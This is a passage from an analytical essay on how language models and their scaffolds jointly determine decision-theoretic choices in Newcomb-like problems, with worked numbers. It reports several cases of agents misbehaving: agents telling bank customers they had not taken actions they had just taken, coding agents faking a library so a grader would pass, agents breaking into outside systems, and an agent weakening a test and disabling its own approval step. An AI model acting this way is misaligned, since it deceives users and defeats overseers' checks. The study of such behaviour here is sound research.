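| Zhang and colleagues | 3% | 88% | 9% |

Only the MedicalHarness figures exclude random variation between runs. In the banking study, each average is based on 156 cases and has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so chance could account for a good part of the 42%.

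Much of the remaining difference comes from the choice of models and scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues picked three models with almost equal scores on a public leaderboard, so differences between models could account for little of the variation in results, and their scaffolds ranged from bare to elaborate. Dan and colleagues compared three working coding agents and included one clearly weaker model. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to long tasks and models of comparable ability, and within those limits the two results are compatible.

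The scaffolds also differ in how many decisions they make for the model. Vatsa and Eiers's telephone-support controller, which made most decisions in code, more than tripled Qwen's score but hardly changed the score of Claude Opus 5.5, which already solved nearly every task. A scaffold that makes the decisions itself can help a weak model much more than one that only changes the format of a tool call.

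### A version of the experiment for decision theory

All five studies measure success or compliance. In a programming task or a refund case, evidential, causal and functional decision theory normally recommend the same action, so a higher score doesn't show which theory the system follows. None of the five includes a Newcomb-like problem.

An experiment that did could cross four models with six scaffolds:

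- The code runs the model's single reply.
- The code takes the majority of 11 replies.
- The code samples eight replies and keeps the one that the model rates highest from 0 to 10.
- The code calculates expected value from the shared question, the news question or the procedure question, which makes three further scaffolds.

Each system would face Newcomb's problem, the toxoplasmosis problem and the transparent boxes problem, along with a control in which a coin toss decides whether the opaque box is filled. All three theories recommend taking both boxes in the control, so a system that takes only one there has probably misread the problem or repeated a familiar answer. With 100 runs per combination, the experiment would need 9,600 decisions, and each rate would have a standard error of at most 5 percentage points.

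Experimenters should use a real predictor, because the model may doubt a prompt that merely states that a predictor is 90% accurate. They could run a copy of the whole system beforehand, including the scaffold, then measure its accuracy and report it truthfully. They should also record the action the code carries out, since the model's explanation may not match that action.

Such an experiment could find a strong interaction even if all the code worked correctly. Suppose model A answers the news question with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while model B reasons that the boxes are already packed and answers 0.5 both times.

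| Model | Shared question | News question |
|---|---|---|
| A | both boxes | one box |
| B | both boxes | one box never scores higher, so both boxes |

Changing the question changes model A's choice but not model B's. The model, the scaffold and their interaction would each account for a third of the variance in one-boxing. Someone who tested only model B would conclude that the written rule had no effect on the system's decision theory, while someone who tested only model A would conclude that the rule determined it.

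### What the weights contribute

Current models already have leanings on Newcomb-like problems. DTBench, a benchmark from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, contains 537 multiple-choice questions about them. According to Epoch AI, which publishes benchmark results, 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers and test competence. The other 130 test attitudes, such as whether a model recommends taking one box. Epoch AI's chart shows accuracy on the first group only. Anyone choosing a scorer can't infer from this accuracy which theory a model favours, because a model can correctly calculate what each theory recommends and still favour any of them.

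When researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory is correct, each named functional decision theory in 100 of 100 replies. In an informal test in early 2026, seven chatbots from seven developers, including Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2, all chose one box in Newcomb's problem. Six of them also answered the smoking version of the toxoplasmosis problem, and all chose to smoke. Choosing one box and choosing to smoke is consistent with functional decision theory.

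The informal test is weak evidence, since it put the questions to each model only a few times and in one main wording. The problems are also famous, so a model may repeat the answer it met most often in training. But the test included a revealing variation, in which the million dollars became $1,001. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. The evidential and functional values are then

one box: 0.99 × 1,001 = 991

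two boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 2,001 = 1,010

All three theories now recommend taking both boxes. DeepSeek and Grok each calculated roughly these figures. DeepSeek switched to taking both boxes, but Grok still took one, even though its own calculation favored two.

The action a scaffold took on Grok's reply would depend on what it extracted. Code that ran the reply's conclusion would take one box, while code that applied argmax to the reply's two expected values would take both. In the second case the written rule governs the choice and corrects an inconsistency in the weights, but only because the model calculated the values correctly before disregarding them.

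### Retraining the scorer

Training can also change the leanings in a model's weights while the code stays the same. In one experiment, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy received 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 2 and the other lost 1. The researchers sampled 16 replies to each prompt, scored each reply by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

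Suppose 12 of the 16 replies cooperate. A cooperator meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors:

cooperate: (11 × 1 − 4 × 1) / 15 = 0.47

defect: (12 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 15 = 1.60

The group averages 0.75, so training discourages the cooperators and reinforces the defectors. Defectors outscore cooperators by 17/15, or about 1.13, whatever the mix. Training therefore always favours defection, even though everyone earns 1 if all cooperate and nothing if all defect. Bell and colleagues proved that value-based learners settle on causal choices for a similar reason, because their estimates compare actions while the policy stays the same. The Kimi experiment used a policy-gradient method, which their theorems don't cover, but training pushed in the same direction.

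The 70 steps of training also changed Kimi's answers outside the game. In 1,000 samples, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On DTBench's 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and 2 moved the other way. The net change of 22 was about 32% of the answers that had been purely evidential.

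Kimi's new attitude depended on context. When the researchers asked whether cooperating with a copy is irrational, Kimi said yes in none of 20 replies before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. When they asked whether an online community known to favour cooperation recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, Kimi said no every time, both before and after training. A few words in a scoring prompt could therefore determine whether the training affects the scores.

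The researchers designed the training to produce the effect easily, and they think it very unlikely that companies would train on games this close to the twin prisoner's dilemma. They didn't use the retrained model as a scorer, but the likely consequence can be worked out. Suppose the code asks a model for the expected payoff of each action against a copy and picks the action with the higher payoff. If the scorer expects the copy to match its choice, it returns 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, and the system cooperates. If the scorer assigns the copy a fixed probability q of cooperating, it returns 2q − 1 for cooperating and 2q for defecting, and the system defects. Both systems use the same argmax, so reviewing the code would not reveal the difference.

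### How the weights can outweigh a correct rule

Scaffolds that calculate expected value rely on the model's stated probability to reflect what it has learned about the case. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* offers two tests of that assumption. A model gives a probability and, in a separate conversation, makes a decision on the same case, and both are then compared with the truth.

The first test checks whether the model's decision carries information that its stated probability leaves out. Suppose the refund model gives 300 claims a probability of 0.7. When the model decides for itself, it refunds 200 of them, of which 160 are valid, and escalates 100, of which 50 are valid. The stated probability is calibrated, since 210 of the 300 claims are valid, but only the model's decisions separate the stronger claims from the weaker ones. Code that receives only the 0.7 refunds all 300.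 Refunding the 100 weaker claims costs 50 × 200 = 10,000, because 50 of them are invalid, while escalating them would have cost 8,000.

The second test checks whether choices shift in the right direction as the stated probability rises, for example towards refunding as a claim looks more likely to be valid. Neither test requires knowing the model's utilities. If a model fails either one, no agent in a broad class of approximate utility maximisers could believe the stated probability and make those choices. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* found failures across four medical settings, though they were small for the strongest models. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, since a model that gave random probabilities and chose at random would pass the first test.

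The separate conversations matter because a model that gives an action and a probability in the same reply may choose the probability to fit the action. For example, it might propose a refund and then write 0.7, although it would have said 0.45 if the code had asked for the probability alone. The code refunds the claim for any figure above 0.6. The log then looks like the record of a careful expected-utility maximiser, and it would pass both tests, because a number chosen to fit the action always agrees with it. A developer can check for this by asking for some probabilities in a fresh call that contains no proposal. If those are consistently lower for actions the model favours, the model was partly choosing its original probabilities to justify those actions.

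The banking study found a related problem in its pipeline, where the model wrote a list of actions before its message to the customer. In several cases the model corrected a date calculation partway through the message, but this came too late to affect the action list, which already included a withdrawal that the bank's rules forbade. More generally, in 26% of the 287 cases with a violation, two language-model judges agreed that the agent had told the customer it had not taken the action it had just taken. Huyut treats that figure as approximate, partly because the customer's scripted follow-up may have invited the denial.

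The model makes many choices that never reach the selection rule. In the refund example, the code compares refunding, refusing and escalating, but the model may decide by itself whether to inspect the receipt first. Refunding immediately costs 60 on average, and deciding after inspection costs 41.8. If the model inspects half the time, the average cost is 50.9, even though the code makes the best available choice every time. Ríos-García and colleagues found that agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of the runs they analysed. These lapses occurred in the model's reasoning, where neither scaffold had a rule to apply.

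An agent can also act in ways that the code doesn't inspect. In Dan and colleagues' benchmark, the code evaluates a patch, the file of changes that the agent submits. Some agents that could not download a software library made a fake one in their workspace, outside the patch, which let the patch pass when the grader ran in the same workspace. Grading in a clean copy removed the fakes. A selector that compares proposed patches would have the same problem if it tested them in the agent's workspace.

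Reasoning models complicate this further because they compare options before proposing one. In one reply from the start of the Kimi training, the model set out the payoffs, concluded that defecting was better whatever the copy did, changed its mind because the copy would reason identically, and went back and forth before choosing to cooperate. The model had done a small search over both actions and argued about decision theory, but the code received only its final choice.

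A best-of-eight scaffold around such a model compares eight options that have each already won an internal comparison. If that comparison nearly always ends the same way, the outer rule rarely has a different option to choose. Training determines which option wins internally, and the Kimi experiment shows that it can reverse the result. If the code lists the options instead, the internal comparison no longer limits the candidates, but the scorer may still settle on a preferred action in its reasoning before it writes any numbers.

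### What a written rule still gives the developer

A rule in code is still useful despite these limits. Developers can test it without a model by supplying the inputs themselves. If the probability that the opaque box is full is 0.9 when the agent takes one box and 0.1 when it takes both, the expected-value function should return one box. If the probability is 0.5 in either case, it should return both. These tests give the same result whichever model the system uses. A model that chooses directly can't be tested this way, and changing its rule means rewriting a prompt or retraining it, with effects that are harder to predict.

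The gain is largest where code can do the whole calculation. The bank's customers could cancel a loan within 14 days, and the models often miscounted the days. Cancellations that the rules did not permit were the most frequent error in the study, with 154 cases. The share of correct cases for this rule was 66.7% with or without the reviewer, plausibly because the reviewer was the same model and made the same mistake. Huyut notes that the natural remedy is ordinary code that compares two dates.

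In Newcomb-like problems, the code can guarantee choices that fit some decision theories more easily than others. With the shared question, the code alone ensures the causal choice, provided a person has correctly listed the facts that the action can't affect. The news question leads to evidential choices only if the model gives different probabilities for the two actions. With the procedure question, the choice depends even more on the model, which must also judge which facts depend on the system's procedure.

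A developer who wants evidential or functional behaviour can have the code supply more of the estimate, for instance by storing the predictor's record that 90% of one-boxers and 10% of two-boxers found the box full. The code then makes the evidential choice without using the model. This works for a problem that somebody has recognised and measured in advance. In an unfamiliar situation, the model first has to notice that another party is predicting the system. If the model describes the situation as an ordinary purchase, no selection rule can supply the missing information.

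The weights can change while the code stays the same, so developers also need to repeat whole-system tests whenever they change the model. They could use a fixed set of Newcomb-like problems, running each one about 60 times before the change and about 60 times after it. That is usually enough to detect a fall in one-boxing from 90% to 70%, but detecting a shift of a few points would take many more runs.

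## Ways to attribute a decision theory to the whole system

Tests of a whole system produce a record of its choices. To conclude from that record that the system follows, for example, causal decision theory, an observer needs a criterion for what following a theory means. The criterion can be based on at least four things: the system's procedure, how well a theory fits its behaviour, how its choices change when its parts are changed, or the function it computes when it chooses.

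The four criteria disagree about one of the systems described earlier. Its model takes one box in 98% of replies to Newcomb's problem, and its code carries out the one of eight replies that a causal scorer rates highest. The system takes one box in 85.1% of runs, because in those runs all eight replies take one box.

### Reading the procedure

Yudkowsky and Soares note that the formula for evidential decision theory can be read as a constraint on the probabilities an agent uses, as advice about what the agent needs to know, or as a series of steps that a person or machine could carry out. On the last reading, we can tell which theory a system follows by inspecting its steps. In the example, the model is prompted to score options by causal expected utility and the code picks the highest-scoring one, so the system follows CDT.

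An auditor can apply this criterion before anyone runs the system. It also separates systems that make the same choices for different reasons, such as a causal agent and an evidential agent that uses the tickle defence. The criterion still applies when the scores come from a neural network. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the theory an agent follows from how it follows it, and they allow the agent's model of the world to be anything from a full probability distribution to a neural network's approximation of one.

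One objection to saying that the whole system follows CDT is that it takes one box in 85.1% of runs. A defender can reply that the theory governs the choice among the options the system considers. In the other 14.9% of runs, the batch contains both kinds of reply, and the system always takes both boxes. People also choose only among options that occur to them. For example, a chess player who overlooks a winning move is still trying to win.

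Whether this reply works depends on whether a decision is a choice among the options a system considers or among all the options it has. In most runs of the example, the system omits the action that CDT recommends, so "follows CDT" accurately describes the last line of code but poorly predicts what the system will do.

### Fitting a theory to behaviour

An observer can ignore the code and look for the theory that best fits the system's choices over many problems. Representation theorems justify this method by showing that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, for some set of beliefs and utilities. The method requires no access to code or weights, so it applies equally to a person, a company or a closed commercial system.

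Suppose the model in the example also pets the kitten in 98% of its replies to the toxoplasmosis problem, and takes only the large box in 98% of its replies to the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. The causal scorer gives higher scores to petting the kitten and to taking both boxes. The system then pets the kitten in practically every run and takes only the large box in 85.1% of runs. Together with its usual choice of one box in the original example, these are the choices a functional agent would make. But the scoring prompt is causal in all three problems, and no part of the system computes a functional expected utility.

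Several theories can also fit the same record equally well. MacDermott and colleagues use two questions to distinguish six theories. The first is whether the agent conditions on its choice, intervenes on it in an ordinary causal model, or intervenes on it in a model that includes logical dependence, such as the link between two copies of one program. The second is whether the agent picks an action in light of what it has observed (an updateful theory) or picks a whole decision rule without conditioning on its observations (an updateless theory). In this table, the twin prisoner's dilemma is a prisoner's dilemma played against an exact copy of the agent.

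| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal (updateful) | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Evidential (updateful) | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateful functional | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | one box | large box only | defect |
| Updateless evidential | one box | large box only | cooperate |
| Functional (updateless) | one box | large box only | cooperate |

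The six theories produce only four patterns. The termite letter would distinguish evidential theory from updateful functional theory. Updateless evidential theory is harder to distinguish from FDT because the two seem to differ only on cases like the smoking lesion, which some philosophers regard as badly defined. MacDermott and colleagues therefore suggest that updateless evidential theory is probably an adequate substitute for FDT.

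An observer who may ascribe any beliefs to the system can also describe a one-boxer as a causal agent with a slight suspicion. Suppose the agent thinks there is a small probability c that somebody is watching and will fill the opaque box only after seeing the agent take that box alone. Taking one box then gains c × 1,000,000 on average and gives up 1,000, so the agent takes one box whenever c is above 0.001. The representation theorem that Yudkowsky and Soares borrow from Joyce doesn't rule this out, because it leaves the constraints on the agent's probabilities as a free parameter. Joyce wrote that decision theories differ on "the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated".

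*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) finds a similar problem with a proposal that counts a system as an agent if its behaviour can be described more briefly using an objective function. A single yes-or-no choice, such as the one in Newcomb's problem, already has a description too short to compress. The proposal also considers only what a system actually does, so a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe looks as if it were optimising the flow of water.

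The best reply is to vary the problems. If the million dollars becomes $1,200 and the predictor is right 90% of the time, an evidential or functional agent expects 0.9 × 1,200 = $1,080 from taking one box and 0.1 × 1,200 + 1,000 = $1,120 from taking both. All the theories in the table then recommend taking both boxes. If the model still takes one box in 98% of replies, the system takes one box 85.1% of the time, and none of the theories fits its behavior.

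The system's errors suggest a fixed habit followed by a filter more than an agent weighing outcomes. An observer could describe the system as a functional agent that makes a mistake in 14.9% of runs, but in most statistical models of choice, mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. In best-of-8, the rate would stay at 14.9% even if the prize rose to a hundred million, unless the higher prize changed the model's replies.

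### Changing the parts

Intervening on a system can reveal things that observing it does not. Ríos-García and colleagues gave every agent the same tools and environment so that they could attribute differences in behaviour to the model or the scaffold. The same method applies to the example, where the effect of changing the scorer can be calculated. Let p be the share of the model's replies that take one box. With a causal scorer, the system takes one box only if all eight replies do, which has probability p⁸. With an evidential scorer, it takes one box unless all eight replies take two, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸.

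| Model's one-boxing rate per reply | System with causal scorer | System with evidential scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 85.1% | practically 100% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| 2% | practically 0% | 14.9% |

Replacing the causal scorer with an evidential one raises the one-boxing rate by 15 percentage points if the model takes one box 98% of the time, and by 99 points if it does so half the time. Replacing the 98% model with the 50% model lowers the rate by 85 points under the causal scorer and by less than one point under the evidential scorer. So neither the model nor the scorer accounts for a fixed share of the decision. With the 98% model and the causal scorer, raising the number of samples N from 8 to 149 lowers the one-boxing rate from 85.1% to 4.9%.

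One might object that such swaps identify the causes of a choice, not a decision theory. A bug that made the parser read "one box" as "both boxes" would reverse the system's behaviour, but nobody would attribute a decision theory to the parser. The criterion therefore needs to be narrower and depend on which variable the system treats as its choice.

MacDermott and colleagues answer this with mechanised causal graphs. For Newcomb's problem, such a graph has two layers. The lower layer contains the decision D, the prediction P and the utility U, with arrows from D and P to U. Each of these variables has a parent in the upper layer, called its mechanism, which fixes how the variable depends on the others in the lower layer. The mechanism of D is the agent's decision rule, written D̃. An arrow also runs from D̃ to the mechanism of P, because a good predictor bases its guess on the rule the agent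 uses. The three main theories do different things to this graph:

- EDT conditions on D. Learning the decision gives evidence about D̃, which gives evidence about the prediction and so about the money.
- CDT intervenes on D. This cuts the arrow from D̃ to D, so the decision carries no information about the prediction.
- FDT intervenes on D̃. The change reaches the money both through the decision and through the prediction.

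A person facing Newcomb's problem can only imagine these operations, but an engineer can carry them out on software. She can read the logs of ordinary runs, which corresponds to conditioning on D. She can let the predictor finish and then overwrite the chosen action at the last line of the code, an intervention on D. Or she can install a version that always returns the same action before the predictor examines the system, an intervention on D̃. Suppose the predictor runs a copy of the whole system once, and fills the opaque box if the copy takes one box. These are the average winnings:

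| Measurement | Copy has different random seeds | Copy has the same seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of ordinary runs | one box 850,763; both 851,763 | one box 1,000,000; both 1,000 |
| Action overwritten after the prediction | one box 850,763; both 851,763 | one box 850,763; both 851,763 |
| Code replaced before the prediction | one box 1,000,000; both 1,000 | one box 1,000,000; both 1,000 |

The experimenter can now compare the scorer's numbers with the measurements. A scorer that rates two boxes 1,000 higher in both columns is estimating the result of a late overwrite, so it is causal however its prompt is worded. An evidential scorer with accurate information would agree with a causal scorer when the seeds differ and disagree when they match. For the middle row, MacDermott and colleagues stress that the experimenter must choose the action from outside, in a way the predictor could not have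 foreseen.

These experiments treat the model as a single block. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) instead reports what happens when the runner-up action is injected into a model's unfinished reasoning. If the action the model was going to take had a probability below 70% at that point, the model switched to the injected action every time. If that probability was 95% or more, it switched in 62.5% of cases. Editing the reasoning text can therefore change what the model chooses, but it has less effect once the model strongly prefers an action. Such edits cannot show what produced that preference.

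### Changing the world

Kenton and colleagues propose a related test, which changes the environment and leaves the system alone. By their definition, an agent is a system that would choose differently if its actions came to have different effects. In their example, a mouse on an icy floor chooses to go left or right. It ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right finds the cheese with probability

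0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and going left with probability 0.30. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has the chance to find this out, the mouse goes left. The rock in the pipe stays the same size when the pipe gets wider.

The test can also separate decision theories. Suppose the experimenter makes the predictor in Newcomb's problem no more accurate than a coin toss and tells the system so. An evidential or functional agent switches from one box to both, while a causal agent takes both boxes in either case. The causal scorer in the example rates two boxes 1,000 higher before and after the change. But if learning of the change makes the model split its replies evenly between one box and two, the system's one-boxing rate falls from 85.1% to 0.4%. The system as a whole then responds to the predictor's accuracy, as an evidential agent would,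 and that response comes entirely from the model's weights.

By this definition, much of a scaffold is not an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat together with its design process is an agent, but that the thermostat alone is not. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. Likewise, if the real cost of a wrong refund rises from 200 to 2,000, the refund code goes on using 200 until a person edits the table. A policy learned by reinforcement learning also cannot adapt once training has stopped. A language model with fixed weights is a harder case, because it can change its behaviour when its prompt describes a change in its environment.

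Applying the definition requires sorting the variables into mechanisms and ordinary variables. In the forum discussion *Discovering Agents*, Roman Leventov objects that the paper gives no rule for doing this, and another commenter asks whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. One of the paper's authors concedes that the formalism relies on the division and suggests basing it on repeated play, where a mechanism is whatever stays fixed within one round and can adapt between rounds. Leventov replies that a reflective agent can change its policy after a single event. That seems right for language models, which can write themselves a new instruction halfway through a task. The division is easier for the code, since N and the scoring prompt normally stay fixed during a run.

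### Identifying the function

In FDT's terms, the question is which function the system's choice computes, and so what a predictor would have to model. For the example system, one predictor might call the bare model once, a second might run the whole system with its own random seeds, and a third might run the whole system with the system's seeds.

| Predictor runs | Prediction is right | Average winnings with causal scorer | With a scorer that prefers one box |
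|---|---|---|---|
| The model, once | 83.7% | 980,149 | 980,000 |
| The whole system, different seeds | 74.6% | 850,912 | 1,000,000 |
| The whole system, same seeds | 100% | 850,912 | 1,000,000 |

The predictor that ignores the scaffold is right more often than the one that simulates the whole system with different seeds. It nearly always predicts one box, which is what the system usually takes, while the full simulation takes both boxes in 14.9% of its own runs. But FDT depends on whether the prediction changes with the system's decision procedure, not on how accurate the prediction is. If an engineer replaces the causal scorer, the bare-model prediction stays the same and the system loses 149 on average. With either full simulation, the prediction changes along with the system, and the same replacement gains about 149,000.

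The bare-model predictor's accuracy is also fragile. When the model takes one box half the time, this predictor is right in 50% of runs, while a full simulation with different seeds is right in 99.2%. To stay reliable when developers change the system, a predictor has to model the sampler, the scorer and the code together.

Under this criterion the example system does not follow FDT, even though it takes one box. An FDT agent facing a full simulation would choose the best output for the function it shares with the simulation, and so would take one box in every run. The example system takes one box out of habit, and its scorer favors two-boxing whenever it can affect the choice.

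The criterion inherits FDT's unsolved problem of how to find out what depends on a function's output. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this problem as technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved claims even though either the claim or its negation must be contradictory, and because people have some ability to notice when others are predicting them.

Software permits a more concrete answer when copies of a system share a physical source. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish between changing the compiled result of one copy's source code and changing how that code compiles everywhere, and an engineer can do either. If she edits one of two deployed copies that play a prisoner's dilemma against each other, the other copy does not change, and she measures the effect relevant to updateless causal theory. If she edits the shared repository and redeploys,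 both copies change, and she measures the effect relevant to FDT. This method does not help with a predictor that has never seen the code and has learned to imitate the system from its past choices, or with two teams that wrote the same selection rule independently.

A further problem is that one system computes many functions. "The system's answer to this exact prompt" and "the system's answer to any wording of Newcomb's problem" are different functions, and a predictor could model either. The natural remedy is to use whichever function the particular predictor's guess depends on. Attribution then depends on the situation, so the same system could rightly treat its choice as fixing one predictor's guess but having no bearing on another's.

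### The pair, the weights or the parts

Three of the criteria raise the question of what the theory would belong to. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, argue that attributing an action to an agent requires identifying the system that acted, which they identify as the model and harness together. A language model on its own has no persistent loop. It becomes an agent only when something around it supplies at least a memory, to carry state from one call to the next, and tools to act with.

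The same model can behave very differently in different harnesses. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks in a harness built for those tasks and 6.7% in a general-purpose one. After its agents broke into outside systems in July 2026, OpenAI ran preliminary experiments and reported that models' measured propensity to compromise out-of-scope infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when they run under a production harness and system prompt instead of the research set-up. The company measured this itself, on one evaluation. Results like these are good reasons to call the model and harness together the agent, but weaker reasons to think that the pair has one decision theory, since a group of people can also act together without sharing one.

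The boundary of the pair is not sharp either, as Gertler and colleagues acknowledge, because developers train models with particular harnesses. If developers trained the example model inside its best-of-8 scaffold until the system took one box 98% of the time, the model's own two-boxing rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.25%, since 0.9975⁸ is about 0.98. Part of what the weights had learned would then be a response to the scaffold. Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar situation, in which a human may override an agent's actions, and conclude that ignoring the override is generally suboptimal for the agent.

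Harnesses can also change during a run, when agents edit their own tools and settings. Gertler and colleagues describe an agent that first weakens a test, then gives a new tool write access, and finally switches off the approval step for that tool. The loss of control may not be visible in any single edit. They propose recording the configuration at the start and end of each run, and every material change in between. Attributing a decision theory to the system requires the same records, because an agent with write access to the example scaffold could change N from 8 to 149 and become a two-boxer.

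A causal scorer could recommend such an edit even though it replaces the scorer's own theory. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that CDT advises an agent to stop using CDT in future dilemmas while keeping it for Newcomb-like problems already under way. Suppose the code offers the option of installing a scorer that prefers one box, and the predictor will later run a copy of the whole system. Before the prediction, the edit raises average winnings from 850,912 to 1,000,000, so the causal scorer rates it highest. After the prediction, the same edit loses 149, so the scorer rejects it. The system might therefore stop following CDT as soon as it has the opportunity.

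When the scaffolding code changes the model's choices little, the system's decision theory is better attributed to the weights. With a single sample, the example system takes one box in 98% of runs, which is the model's own rate. Many products also use the same model in different scaffolds, so whatever the weights contribute is common to all of them. The number of lines is a poor measure of a scaffold's effect, because the effect also depends on the model. With two samples and a causal scorer, one-boxing falls from 98% to 96% for the example model, but from 50% to 25% for a model that splits its replies evenly.

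At the other extreme, the theory can belong to the scaffold alone. If the code lists both actions and stores every probability and payoff, the model plays no part in the choice.

Another view is that only the parts have theories. When an agent chooses actions to please an overseer, Oesterheld finds two decision theories, one in the agent and one in the reward formula. His theorem identifies which one prevails, and in the cases it covers, the whole system behaves exactly as one theory recommends. That counts against the view, because the whole then has a theory too. But his proofs require both parts to compute some form of expected utility, and a sampler with a 98% habit does not, so the result doesn't carry over to the example. There, one can still say that the scorer follows CDT, the sampler follows no particular theory and the system has no theory.

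The number of decision theories in a system may depend on how finely it is described. Kenton and colleagues examine actor-critic learning, in which a critic estimates the reward of each action and an actor picks the action with the best estimate. In a detailed graph, their method finds two agents. The critic responds to changes in how the world produces rewards, while the actor responds only to the critic. A coarser graph of the system, with fewer variables, contains one agent, and they regard both graphs as accurate. One of them expects a coarser description to preserve the presence of some agency, but not the number of agents.

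Some descriptions are still wrong. A graph that represents the critic as an agent and the actor as a mere mechanism wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence the world. Attributing a theory to the scorer alone could lead to the same mistake about a best-of-N system, because the scorer only rates replies and nothing in its prompt indicates that the code will carry out the highest-rated one.

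### How far a scaffold separates the decision from the beliefs

Each of these candidates assumes that a decision process is a distinct thing that could have a theory. Agent research from before language models is often criticized for taking this for granted. According to this criticism, the research assumed that an agent's decision process could be detached from its model of the world and connected to another, that it would be short enough for people to understand, and that it would approach an ideal theory as systems grew more capable. The formal definitions do separate the decision process from the beliefs it uses. In Yudkowsky and Soares's notation, evidential decision theory is a function, EDT(P, x), that takes a set of beliefs P and an observation history x and returns an action, so the same function can be used with any P.

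Critics reply that in a neural network, the same weights hold what the model knows and how it chooses. The network learns concepts such as cause and hypothesis and stores them in the same tangled way as everything else, and nobody can separate the part that decides and attach it to different knowledge. If this is right, the answer to a question like "is this model a causal decision theorist?" may be no more precise than the model's choices allow.

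Scaffolds restore some of the old separation. The refund controller's rule is one line that people can read, and developers can connect it to a different model without changing it. The same is true of the example system's rule, but its effect depends on the model. Replacing the 98% model with the 50% model, while keeping the rule the same, lowers one-boxing from 85.1% to 0.4%. If the code lists both options, the same swap changes nothing, because the model's habits no longer determine which actions reach the rule.

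What the model supplies therefore matters more than whether the code contains a decision rule. If the model supplies only the probability of a fact that the action cannot affect, the code makes the decision. If it supplies the candidate actions, it limits what the code can choose. If it supplies a single score for each candidate, the code only picks the highest score.

Even when the model supplies only a probability, its bias for or against an action can affect the number. Getting the probability from a fresh call that names no action reduces this problem, but this is possible only for causal scores, because the prompts for evidential and functional scores have to mention the action.

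A decision rule written in code gives no reason to expect more capable systems to approach an ideal theory. A better model may give the rule better probabilities, but a system whose scaffold uses the shared question will take both boxes however capable the model is, until a person or the agent itself edits the prompt.
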